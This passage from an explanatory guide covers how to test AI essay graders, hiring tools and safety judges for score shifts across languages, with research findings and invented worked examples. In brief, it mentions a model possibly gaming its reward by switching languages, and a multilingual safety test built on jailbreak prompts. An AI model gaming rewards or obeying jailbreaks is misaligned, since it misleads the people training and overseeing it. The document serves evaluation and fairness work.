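To extend this to other languages, the tester can write a scholarship application in English and plant ten faults in it. Three are serious: a budget with the wrong total, a project that ends before it starts and a required question with no answer. The other seven range from a weak example to a misspelt name. Experienced reviewers agree beforehand on how severe each fault is. *FEANEL* (2025), a set of tests on English learners' writing, warns that severity ratings may not carry over to another language. Keeping the application in English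 avoids this problem.

The tester then gives the model the draft 20 times with an English request and 20 times with a Hindi one, each in a new conversation. The requests should match in formality, because *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* found that a sophisticated tone makes some models more deferential. The tester repeats the procedure with a corrected copy of the draft, for a total of 80 critiques.

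To count faults blind, the coders should not know which language a critique came from. The tester translates the Hindi critiques into English and sends the English ones through Hindi and back, so that all of them read like translations. Bilingual readers code severity and praise from the originals, without seeing the marks or knowing which copy of the draft the model read. These results are invented:

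| Measure | English request | Hindi request |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark, flawed draft | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Planted faults named | 150 of 200 (75%) | 132 of 200 (66%) |
| Serious faults named | 54 of 60 (90%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Serious faults named and described as serious | 45 of 60 (75%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| False criticisms per critique | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Praise phrases per critique, flawed draft | 2.1 | 4.0 |
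| Praise phrases per critique, corrected draft | 4.3 | 4.4 |

The marks are identical, but a student who asks in Hindi is less than half as likely to be told that a serious fault is serious. Serious faults account for almost all of the difference in how often faults are named. The other seven faults are named at rates of 69% and 66%.

Comparing praise for the flawed and corrected drafts helps account for cultural norms, because better work should receive more praise, whatever amount is customary in a language. When the faults are corrected, praise roughly doubles in English but hardly changes in Hindi, so students can learn almost nothing about a draft's quality from the Hindi praise.

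False criticisms matter because a model could name every planted fault by criticizing everything. Coders should count a criticism as false only after checking the draft, which may contain real faults that nobody planted. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) scores positive and negative comments on essays by precision and recall, and scores a human rater the same way. Here precision is about 93% in both languages, so the Hindi critiques omit faults but do not invent more of them.

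The critiques name an average of 2.7 serious faults in English and 1.95 in Hindi. If the standard deviation is 0.8 in each language, the 95% margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × 0.8 × √(2 ÷ 20), or 0.5. Variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the gap of 0.75. But all 80 critiques concern one application, and the model might handle other faults differently. The tester needs to test several drafts with different faults before drawing conclusions about Hindi feedback in general.

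To help locate the cause, the tester can collect 20 more critiques, making the request in Hindi but asking for the reply in English. If the missing faults reappear, writing the feedback in Hindi caused the model to omit them. If they are still missing, the Hindi request has changed what the model checks for in the draft.

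## Checking AI scores against human markers in each language

A judge that gives an answer 6 out of 10 in every language and on every run is consistent, but it is still wrong if the answer deserves 4. Testers can catch some of these mistakes by using planted errors and questions with known answers. But the correct mark for an essay is whatever competent markers would give it, so testers have to compare the judge's marks with theirs.

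Each language needs its own human-marked sample. An AI judge whose scores match teachers' scores in English may still be too generous in Swahili, and testing it on English essays cannot detect that.

### What comparisons with people have found

An early study shows that an AI grader can give the same score every time and still be wrong. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's scores with more than 20,000 human judgments. Three people rated each of about 7,300 texts, which a writing tool had produced in English and eight other languages. On quality scales from 0 to 2, GPT-4 gave most texts a 2. It almost never gave a lower score to Chinese or Brazilian Portuguese texts that the human raters disagreed about. Yet at temperature zero, it repeated the same score and justification in all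 five runs.

GPT-4 also agreed with human raters less in some languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, its agreement with the majority human verdict was 0.97 in English and 0.78 in Japanese. Agreement among the human raters was 0.98 in English and 0.91 in Japanese, so disagreement between people explains only part of the drop. Most of the texts were good, so a judge that always gave a score of 2 would also have agreed with people often. GPT-4 is long out of date, and none of the languages was low-resource, but the study's advice to collect human judgments in every language before using a judge still applies.

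Newer AI judges can be too strict instead. Yeom and colleagues rated factual answers themselves and accepted more of them than their AI judge did. On one set of questions, the gap in acceptance rates was zero in English and Korean, 11.3 percentage points in Chinese and 14.0 in Hindi. With about 50 answers per language, the margin of error for the Hindi figure is roughly 10 points. Only one person rated each language, so a lenient Hindi rater could have produced the same gap.

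*M-GATE* (2026) found that AI and human scores agreed at least as closely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. However, it compared the average of three AI judges with the average of three people, and averaging cancels many individual errors. A school that uses one AI judge may see weaker agreement. The AI judges also agreed with one another more closely than the people did (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure, was 0.82 for the AI judges and 0.69 for the people). This could reflect better judgment or shared mistakes.

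### A safety test in ten languages

In January 2026, government AI institutes and agencies from eight countries and the European Union published *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well an AI judge labels unsafe replies. The teams translated English prompts into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, crime and intellectual property, and included jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules. Two open models replied to the prompts. A third model and human annotators then labelled the replies as acceptable or unacceptable.

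The AI and human labels differed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages. They differed most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin Chinese (10.6%). The disagreement rate was between 6.7% and 8.9% in French, Korean and Farsi, and no more than 5% in Cantonese, English, Malay and Swahili.

The rates do not follow the amount of training text. Japanese, a high-resource language, had the highest rate, while Swahili was among the lowest.

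The judge and the annotator disagreed most often about replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The reply explained what the test required and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted it because it was factual and contained a warning, but the annotator rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the test.

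The differences between languages are less certain than these rates suggest. Most languages had few annotators, and the analysis used one run per language. The Canadian team tested Cantonese without the jailbreaks, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages. The rates also don't show how often the judge was too lenient and how often it was too strict.

### Good and bad work in 122 languages

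Human marking in dozens of languages is expensive. *MM-Eval* avoids it in one test by using material whose quality is obvious. The test uses 50 reading-comprehension exercises in each of 122 languages from Belebele, which human translators prepared. Each exercise also has a bad version that combines a passage, a question and answer options that do not belong together, with the same combinations used in every language. A competent judge should score the originals high and the scrambled versions low.

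Scores moved towards the middle in low-resource languages, where the originals got lower scores than in high-resource languages and the scrambled versions got higher ones. Prometheus 2, an open judge, gave one original exercise a 5 in English and a 1 in Malayalam, where it called the question "disconnected from the passage". It gave a scrambled exercise a 1 in English and a 5 in Amharic, where it praised how well the passage supported the question.

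A judge that guesses more would do this, and more guessing was one possible explanation for the higher scores Zhou and colleagues found for weak responses.

The researchers summarise the effect in a consistency index. For each language, they take the gap between the average scores of good and bad exercises, then calculate:

index = average over languages of (gap in that language ÷ largest gap in any language)

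If the gap is 3.0 points in English, 2.4 in Hindi and 1.2 in Amharic, the index is (1 + 0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.73. The proprietary judges scored about 0.8 or higher, and the open judges and reward models mostly stayed below 0.6. But a judge with a gap of 0.1 points in every language would get a perfect 1 while barely telling a real exercise from a scrambled one. A judge that adds two points to every Swahili score would also get a 1, because the gap stays the same. Testers should therefore report the average scores alongside the index.

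In the benchmark's other tests, judges picked the better of two responses 68.9% of the time on average. Their accuracy was lower in low-resource languages than in English, by 12.8% on language puzzles and 18.4% on safety. They did better on mathematics in low-resource languages, possibly because the model that wrote the wrong solutions made more obvious mistakes in those languages.

Only the chat comparisons use human rankings, and they cover seven languages, none of them low-resource. The benchmark is good evidence that AI judges in 2024 missed obvious faults in low-resource languages, but it cannot show how closely their marks match a teacher's on ordinary student work.

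### How often researchers check every language

The survey *Challenges and Recommendations* also recorded how each of its 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource use checked its judge. These counts come from its notes on the individual papers:

| Comparison with people or known answers | Papers |
|---|---|
| In every language used | 15 |
| In some of the languages | 3 |
| In English only | 2 |
| In languages the paper does not name | 3 |
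| None | 10 |

Two of the 15 papers in the first row used only one language. Of the 29 papers that used more than one, 13 checked AI scores against human markers in every language, but not all of those 13 report a separate result for each. One study of exam grading found a correlation of 0.948 with expert markers, but it pooled the English and German answers, so the figure could hide a weaker result in one language.

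The languages that researchers skip are often the ones where checking AI scores against human ratings would be most useful. One team built an AI judge of dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where ratings already existed. Another used an AI judge in 18 languages, including Yoruba and Telugu, and treated its verdicts as correct. By contrast, Watts and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human raters in ten Indian languages. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.49 when GPT-4 chose between two answers and 0.31 when it scored answers separately. Agreement on separate scores was especially low in Bengali and Odia.

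Newer work has the same gaps. Mehrabi and colleagues had human scores outside English for only one dataset, of translations into African languages, so nobody has checked their judges' marks for summaries, answers and mathematics outside English. For budget reasons, *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026) compared its judge with native speakers in only eight of 23 languages. In comparisons involving one model, the judge agreed with people 75.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.19, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement.

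### Separating severity from quality

If the judge and the teachers mark the same answers, a tester can simply compare their averages. In a real exam, though, each teacher marks a different pile, and one pile may contain better answers. The many-facet Rasch model, introduced earlier for measuring score shifts, can allow for this. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, extend it with a term for how a rater treats a particular group of texts. With language as the group, the model is:

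log [P(mark k) ÷ P(mark k − 1)] = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold − language term

As before, quality is a property of the answer, difficulty of the criterion and severity of the marker. The threshold is how hard it is to move from mark k − 1 to mark k. The new language term is how much stricter than usual a marker is in one language, and a negative value means the marker is more lenient.

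All the terms are in logits, the units of log odds. Suppose the explanation in a falling-stone answer has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between 2 and 3 marks is 0.3. A bilingual teacher and an AI judge both have an overall severity of 0.2. The teacher is equally strict in both languages, but the judge's language term is +0.4 in English and −0.4 in Swahili:

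| Marker and language | Log odds of 3 marks over 2 | Chance of 3, if the mark is 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, either language | 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 62% |
| AI judge, English | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 52% |
| AI judge, Swahili | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 71% |

The language terms show that the AI judge is too strict in English and too lenient in Swahili. Overall severity alone would make it look as strict as the teacher, because the two errors offset each other.

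The model cannot estimate those terms if the English and Swahili answers are unrelated and nobody marks both. Higher marks in Swahili could then mean better answers or more lenient marking. The tester has to link the languages, either by using translated answers and giving each answer and its translation the same quality value, or by using markers who are equally strict in both languages.

The tester also has to put people and AI judges on the same scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits the statistical model to the two groups separately, so their severities are not directly comparable. Sachdeva and Boudol first used human ratings to estimate the hatefulness of social media comments and the difficulty of ten survey questions. They then held those values fixed while estimating the severity of nine AI models. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person.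 Their severity also depended on which group a comment targeted, with statistically significant differences in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. The comments were mostly in English, so the study demonstrates the method but does not measure any effect of language.

A single language term can miss the pattern in *MM-Eval*. If a judge scores weak Swahili answers one mark too high and strong ones one mark too low, the errors may cancel and leave the term near zero. Estimating separate thresholds for each language would help detect this, because the outer thresholds move further apart when marks cluster in the middle.

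### An audit of essay marks in Portuguese and English

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most thorough study of AI judges' severity. Twelve judges marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 11 of them also marked 1,400 English student essays. Each judge marked every essay three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The full set of tests took 110,571 calls to the models and cost about $460.

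These are the results for six judges. The differences from the human marks are percentages of the marking scale, and the English figures average four sets of essays:

| Judge | Portuguese, difference from human marks | Portuguese, correlation with human marks | English, difference from human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.6 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
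| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.7 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

On the ENEM's scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient and the strictest judge differed by 219 points, but all 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. A school that chose a judge by correlation would therefore miss this difference. In English, the judges' average marks differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the set, while the two trained people who marked each set differed by only about 1%.

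Repeated marking made the judges' scores more stable, but the scores stayed far from the human marks. Even with scores averaged over three runs, the best judge was closer to one trained marker than the two markers were to each other on only one of the four English sets.

Some of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. He expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people, but the changes were no larger than chance could produce. He also expected a new model version to shift severity without changing agreement with people. All five version changes shifted severity, by up to 133 points, but four of them also clearly changed agreement. An initial comparison suggested that judges were at least as prone as people to halo, the tendency for an overall impression to influence the marks on separate criteria. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays and criteria,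 no judge showed more halo than the more affected human marker.

### What the audit can show about language

The Portuguese essays in the table are not translations of the English ones, and the students, topics, marking scales and rubrics all differ. Trained pairs marked the English essays, while undocumented markers from essay-correction websites marked the Portuguese ones. The table therefore can't establish whether Llama is lenient in Portuguese and harsh in English.

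Differences between the human markers cannot explain all of the variation between languages. In Portuguese, Llama's marks are 21.9 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, while in English they are 0.7 points lower. Both judges marked the same essays, so the human marks cancel out of both comparisons. Something other than the human standard therefore changed how the judges compare, but it need not be language. When Sunkavalli had the judges give the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks, similar to the range of −0.84 to +0.42 between the Portuguese and English essays.

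The audit is therefore strong evidence that a judge's severity in one exam does not carry over to another, but it does not show whether Portuguese itself affects the scores. Translating a sample of essays in both directions and marking them with one rubric would separate the effect of the language from that of the exam.

Its analysis of weak and strong essays shows a problem with testing for the pattern in *MM-Eval*. Judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Even a perfect judge would produce some of this difference, because an essay with a very low mark has often had an unusually harsh marker, and a second opinion will tend to be higher. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one marker's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other marker's. The judges still compressed the scale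 on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth. A tester who wants to compare weak and strong work therefore needs two independent human marks for each answer.

### Linking the human markers

Human markers may also be stricter in one language than in another. No published study appears to have measured this for people marking equivalent work, and the comparisons above rarely control for it. The Canadian annotators in the safety test judged Cantonese replies by Canadian law. T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright in Canada, so a prompt about copying *The Waste Land*, meant to test whether models assist with infringement, was harmless by that standard. Annotators in a country with longer copyright terms might label the same reply differently, in which case the AI judge could match only one set of labels.

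Suppose 40 falling-stone answers exist in both English and Swahili, and receive these invented average marks:

| Marker | English versions | Swahili versions |
|---|---|---|
| English-language teachers | 5.5 | – |
| Swahili-language teachers | – | 6.1 |
| Bilingual teachers | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| AI judge | 5.5 | 6.1 |

The AI judge's average marks match the local teachers' in each language, so checking each language separately would show no problem with them. But the bilingual teachers give both versions the same average. By their standard, the Swahili-language teachers are 0.6 marks more generous than the English-language ones, and the judge's marks differ by the same amount. If both groups of students compete for the same scholarship, the judge's marks are unfair to those who write in English, even though they agree with the local teachers'.

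Exam designers face a similar problem with translated questions. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, estimated the difficulty of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages from the answers of 102 language models. The order of difficulty was similar in German and Russian (correlation 0.72) but not in French and Telugu (0.19). To put two languages on one scale, they used the quarter of the problems whose difficulty rank varied least as anchors, then looked for other problems that had become harder or easier relative to these. This method would miss a change that made every problem equally harder in Telugu. Answers with agreed marks can serve as anchors for comparing human markers across languages, provided that people who read both languages first confirm that both versions of each answer deserve the same mark.

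Two local teachers can check the AI's scores by independently marking 100 answers in each language without seeing the AI's marks. If the differences between the AI's marks and the teachers' have a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error for the average difference is 0.29 marks. The difference between the two teachers' marks shows how much disagreement is normal. This can be considerable. For example, the Japanese physicians who checked medical answers initially agreed on only about three-quarters of the criteria.

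Bilingual teachers then mark 40 answers that exist in both languages. Each teacher should mark 20 answers in English and the other 20 in Swahili, so that nobody sees both versions of the same answer. This takes at least two teachers, with the second marking each answer in the language the first did not. If the teachers share a preference for one language, the Rasch model's estimates of the work's true quality will include that preference, so they should come from different schools and include native speakers of each language.

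## Estimating the effect on exams, hiring and content filters

A difference in scores has practical consequences only if it changes a decision, such as who passes an exam or which applicants a company interviews. To estimate how many decisions change, a tester needs to know the size of the shift, the spread of the scores and the pass mark.

### From a score shift to a pass rate

If scores roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then:

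pass rate = Φ((average score + shift − pass mark) ÷ standard deviation)

Suppose scores in both English and Swahili are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8 on a five-point scale, and the pass mark is the average English score, so half of the English answers pass. If equivalent Swahili answers score 0.4 points higher on average, about the gap that Zhou and colleagues measured between languages, the Swahili pass rate is Φ(0.4 ÷ 0.8), or about 69%, where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the Swahili pass rate would be 63%.

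The effect also depends on where the pass mark is:

| Pass mark, relative to the English average | English pass rate | Swahili pass rate | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 below | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 |
| 0.8 below | 84.1% | 93.3% | 9.2 |
| At the average | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 |
| 0.8 above | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| 1.6 above | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |

On an exam that nearly everyone passes, the shift changes fewer than two results in a hundred. It also changes few results when the pass mark is very high, but there the ratio between the two groups' pass rates matters too. At the highest pass mark in the table, an applicant writing in Swahili is almost three times as likely to pass as an equally good applicant writing in English.

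A constant shift has no effect if students compete only with others who wrote in the same language. Suppose 1,000 applicants write in English, an equally strong group of 1,000 write in Swahili, and a foundation has 200 scholarships. If it reserves 100 for each language, the shift doesn't change who receives them. If it gives them to the 200 applicants with the highest scores overall, about 142 go to those who wrote in Swahili and 58 to those who wrote in English.

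Decisions can also change when the averages are equal. If the pass mark is at the average in both languages and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, then:

share of answers that pass in only one language = arccos(r) ÷ π

If English and Swahili scores have a correlation of 0.8, 20% of answers pass in one language and fail in the other. Half of those answers pass only in English and half only in Swahili, so the pass rates match. The tester should compare this 20% with the share of answers whose result changes between two English runs.

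These formulas are most useful before a test, for judging how large a shift would be acceptable. Once the tester has parallel scores, counting the answers that pass in only one language is better, because real scores are often whole numbers that cluster around a few values. The scores should come from the exam in question, since the audit of Portuguese and English essays found that a judge's severity in one exam does not carry over to another.

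Human checks near the pass mark, such as New Zealand's, can catch the affected answers if they cover a range at least as wide as the shift. In the example with the pass mark at the average, markers would have to recheck the 19% of Swahili answers that passed by less than 0.4 points.

### English essays with Spanish words in them

Bilingual students sometimes mix their languages, for instance by writing "océano" in an English essay. Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, tested whether this costs them marks. They took 5,875 English essays by students in grades 7 to 10 and used a program to alter them in four ways:

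- spelling errors
- Spanish nouns, such as "Tierra" for "Earth"
- Spanish words that resemble the English ones, such as "océano"
- mixed phrases, such as "en la Earth"

The program changed 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the eligible words. GPT-4o graded every original twice and every altered version once, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt instructions were to grade the content and ignore language errors.

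The altered essays tended to lose marks, and they lost more as the number of changes grew. GPT-4o deducted these marks despite an instruction to ignore language errors. ChatGPT had no such instruction in the 2023 German exam.

Marks also became less predictable, nearly always varying more between an original and its altered version than between two gradings of the original. When the program replaced 40% of the eligible words with similar Spanish ones, one weak essay fell from 45 to 0 and another rose from 15 to 60. Those are among the most extreme results from 1,767 weak essays, and the paper doesn't show how far the most extreme marks moved when GPT-4o graded an original again.

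Spelling errors had the largest effect, but the comparison is uneven because a 20% change in spelling affected a fifth of all the words in an essay, while a 20% change in nouns affected only a fifth of the nouns. The program also switched languages at random, which students don't do. No bilingual teachers marked the altered essays, so it is unclear how many marks an essay should lose when most of its eligible words have changed and its meaning may be harder to follow.

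The study did not translate any essays, so it cannot show how GPT-4o would grade an essay written entirely in Spanish, but it shows that a school whose students mix languages needs to test the AI grader on mixed answers as well as translated ones.

### Bias by the writer's first language

A grader might also treat students differently when all of them write in English. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Gemma 3 27B trained on 480 scored essays. It graded 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, with 1,100 from each of 11 first-language groups. The model put 77.8% of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as the human raters. Within every band, it gave higher scores to writers with a European first language than to those with an East Asian one.

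Some of that difference may be deserved, because the bands are wide. Human raters placed 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, but 17% of the Japanese speakers'. If the human scores in each group follow a bell curve, these shares imply that German speakers' medium-band essays deserved about 3.2 on average and Japanese speakers' about 3.0. Gayed could not compare exact scores because the public dataset contains only the bands. He also describes earlier work by Liu, Qi and Lu, in which a trained version of GPT-3.5 graded all four groups more leniently than human raters did, and German speakers most leniently.

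To detect bias by first language, the tester has to compare AI and human marks for each first-language group. A translation test would not detect this bias, because translating an essay changes the language of the work but not the writer's first language. A separate pass mark for each work language would not correct it either, since all the essays are in English.

### Job applications and official requests

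The most direct test of a hiring system is to translate a set of CVs and check whether it shortlists the same people. Most of the evidence is less direct, and much of it comes from software that matches CVs to vacancies by similarity rather than from AI judges.

*conSultantBERT* (2021) describes a system for matching CVs to vacancies at a multinational company. Many job descriptions in the Netherlands were in Dutch, while about 10% of CVs were in English. The paper warns that a CV's language correlates with nationality, so a system that favours one language may discriminate by nationality even if it has no nationality data. It also shows a slight tendency for Dutch sentences to match other Dutch sentences more closely, which would favour a Dutch CV for a Dutch vacancy.

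Developers have since tried to reduce this problem. In *Mitigating Language Bias in Cross-Lingual Job Retrieval*, Laosaengpha, Tativannarat and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of language bias and report a large reduction in their own matching model. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (2026) reports that the competition's leading systems did almost as well at matching between English and Spanish as in the multilingual setting. But a system with good matching accuracy can still rank an English CV above its own Spanish translation.

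An employer can use a swap test to check whether a CV's language affects who is shortlisted. Suppose a system picks ten people from 50 Dutch CVs. The tester replaces one CV at a time with its English translation, keeps the other 49 in Dutch, and records whether that person joins or drops off the shortlist. Rerunning the original pool several times shows how often the shortlist changes by chance. Repeating the test with 50 English CVs, and translating one at a time into Dutch, shows whether the system favours Dutch or whichever language most of the CVs use.

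For decisions on written requests, Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, provide a closer comparison. They used 70 short cases, including job offers, mortgages, scholarships and visas, and had a reviewer check the Dutch translations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had to answer yes or no to each request. The researchers varied the applicant's age, gender and background and recorded the probability of a yes:

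| Model | Average probability of "yes", English | Average probability of "yes", Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 81.4% |

The study is about demographic bias, but GPT-3.5's 26-point gap between English and Dutch is much larger than any of its gaps between demographic groups over the full set of cases, which were at most 4.4 points in English and 5.6 in Dutch. A company that had tested GPT-3.5 for fairness by gender and background, in one language at a time, would have missed the difference between the languages.

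GPT-4o's averages in the two languages are close, though it may still have approved different requests in each. The instructions changed language along with the requests, so the study cannot separate their effects. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date.

The first-language problem also appears in hiring. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini scored anonymised interview transcripts from 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers, and the Indian transcripts scored lower on all four measures. As in the 2023 exams, the two sets of answers came from different people, so the scores alone cannot show how much of the gap was bias.

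### University advice in six languages

Students also use AI to decide where to apply. *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as advisers, giving them the same request in English, Chinese, Japanese, French, German and Korean to rate three universities at a time out of ten. In one example, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 in English and 10 in Chinese, and its Chinese explanation dismissed the university's drawbacks.

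For each country, they calculated:

local-language bonus = average score in the country's language − average score over all six languages

| Model | US | UK | China | Japan | France | Germany | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.52 | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

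The six-language average includes the local language, so the bonus is smaller than the gap between the local language and the other five. If each language counts equally, GPT-4's bonus of 0.52 for China means that Chinese universities scored 0.62 points higher in Chinese than in the other languages on average. The formula also doesn't correct for a model scoring every university higher in Chinese. Another analysis in the paper corrects for this by subtracting each language's average, and models still tend to favour countries where the language is spoken.

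A higher score in the local language could be reasonable, because someone who asks in Chinese probably reads Chinese and may be better suited to a university that teaches in it. To test this, the researchers could have described the same student in all six prompts, including nationality and the languages the student speaks. If Tsinghua still scored higher in Chinese, the student's suitability would not explain the difference.

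The people at risk are students who get a one-sided recommendation because of the language they asked in. The experiment included no admissions decisions, and the models did not read any applications.

### Content filters and training

A safety filter should block nearly all harmful text, so its cutoff is usually far from the average score. Suppose 2.3% of harmful English replies score high enough to get through. If harmful Swahili replies score half a standard deviation higher, 6.7% get through, as in the last row of the pass-rate table. Lenient scoring therefore harms mostly Swahili speakers, even though it appears to favour them. The 43-point acceptance gap reported earlier does not apply to a filter this strict.

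Too much strictness causes the opposite harm by removing acceptable posts. An older example is Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara et al., 2023) reported that it rated German text as more toxic than equivalent text in other languages, so a site with one threshold would remove more German comments. Jigsaw will close the service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Websites that replace it with an AI judge will have to recheck their thresholds in every language.

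Shifts can also affect the data developers use to train models. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring tenth of a large multilingual collection, languages with inflated scores will be overrepresented, just as Swahili applicants were in the scholarship example. Some of the extra texts will be worse than the English ones they displace.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model in training could also learn to raise its reward by changing language. Their experiment does not test this, because each response was in the same language as its request. A reward model that gives Hindi replies inflated scores when the request is in Hindi might still give a low score to a Hindi reply to an English question. Many training methods also compare several replies to one request, so a constant bonus for Hindi cancels out if all the replies are in Hindi. A tester can check whether switching languages raises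 the reward by keeping the request in English and scoring the same reply in English and in Hindi.

### Who is harmed, and how much is known

A student who deserved to pass but failed because of a strict score has a reason to appeal, while one who passed because of a lenient score does not. A school that looks for language bias only in its appeals will therefore mostly find cases of strictness. Leniency also does harm, because the student may start the next course without knowing the material. When places are limited, it hurts people who wrote in other languages, and in medicine or engineering it can put the public at risk.

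None of these studies identifies a person who lost a place, a job or a mark in a real decision because of an AI judge's language shift. Meng and colleagues graded real students' essays, as did Gayed, but only for research. Huijzer and Chen used invented cases, and the harm from filters and training is inferred from benchmark scores. The experiment on false statements, described earlier, measured an effect on people, but it concerned the wording of feedback rather than scores.

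Schools and employers that already use AI judges could provide better evidence. They could have bilingual markers recheck a random sample of past decisions in each language, including passes, and report how many the markers would reverse.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classes many of these systems as high-risk. Annex III of the act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Commission's examples show where the boundaries lie:

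| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Proposing grades for work that counts towards a final evaluation | Yes |
| Progress reports that teachers use when deciding final grades | Yes |
| A language app that students choose to use, with no credential | No |
| Ranking CVs or scoring applicants' answers for recruiters | Yes |
| Advising candidates on their own CVs | No |

The education examples come from the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, and the hiring examples from its page on employment. A system can still be classed as high-risk even if a teacher or recruiter can override it. The Commission issued draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026. They are not binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects authorities to use them as a benchmark.

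The duties for these systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a type and model of system lawfully on the market before then can stay on sale without the new duties until its design changes significantly. Some graders and hiring tools may therefore remain outside these rules after that date.

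From that date, the developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. The data must also suit the people and the setting for which the system is intended, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*. Schools and employers that use the systems have duties of their own, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out:

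- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and report the problem if they have reason to think it poses a risk under the act
- keep its logs for at least six months
- tell people that a high-risk system is making or assisting a decision about them

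Neither article mentions language or requires equal scores for translated work. But a developer that sells a grader for Swahili after testing it only in English would find it hard to argue that its test data suits the students. An overseer who doesn't read Swahili would also struggle to notice a shift in scores.

The amendment also allows developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. That could help testers check for bias by first language, which requires some information about the writers. Checking whether grades change with the language of the work is simpler, because testers can compare grades on translated answers without knowing who wrote them.

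## Adjusting scores and pass marks for each language

The simplest way to correct a score shift is to subtract it. The offset is the average amount by which the Swahili versions of parallel answers outscore the English ones, and the tester takes it off every Swahili score:

corrected Swahili score = Swahili score − offset

In this invented example, the judge marks five answers out of ten in both languages, and the pass mark is 6:

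| Answer | English | Swahili | Difference | Swahili, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | +1 | 3.2 |
| B | 5 | 6 | +1 | 5.2 |
| C | 5 | 7 | +2 | 6.2 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 0 | 6.2 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Average | 5.6 | 6.4 | +0.8 | 5.6 |

Before the correction, two answers pass in English and four in Swahili. Afterwards B fails in both languages, but C still passes only in Swahili.

This correction makes the Swahili marks match the English ones, including any mistakes in the English ones. If teachers have marked the answers too, their marks are a better reference, and each language's offset is the average difference between the AI's marks in that language and the teachers' marks. As before, half of the original answers should be in each language.

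### Why the answers have to be parallel

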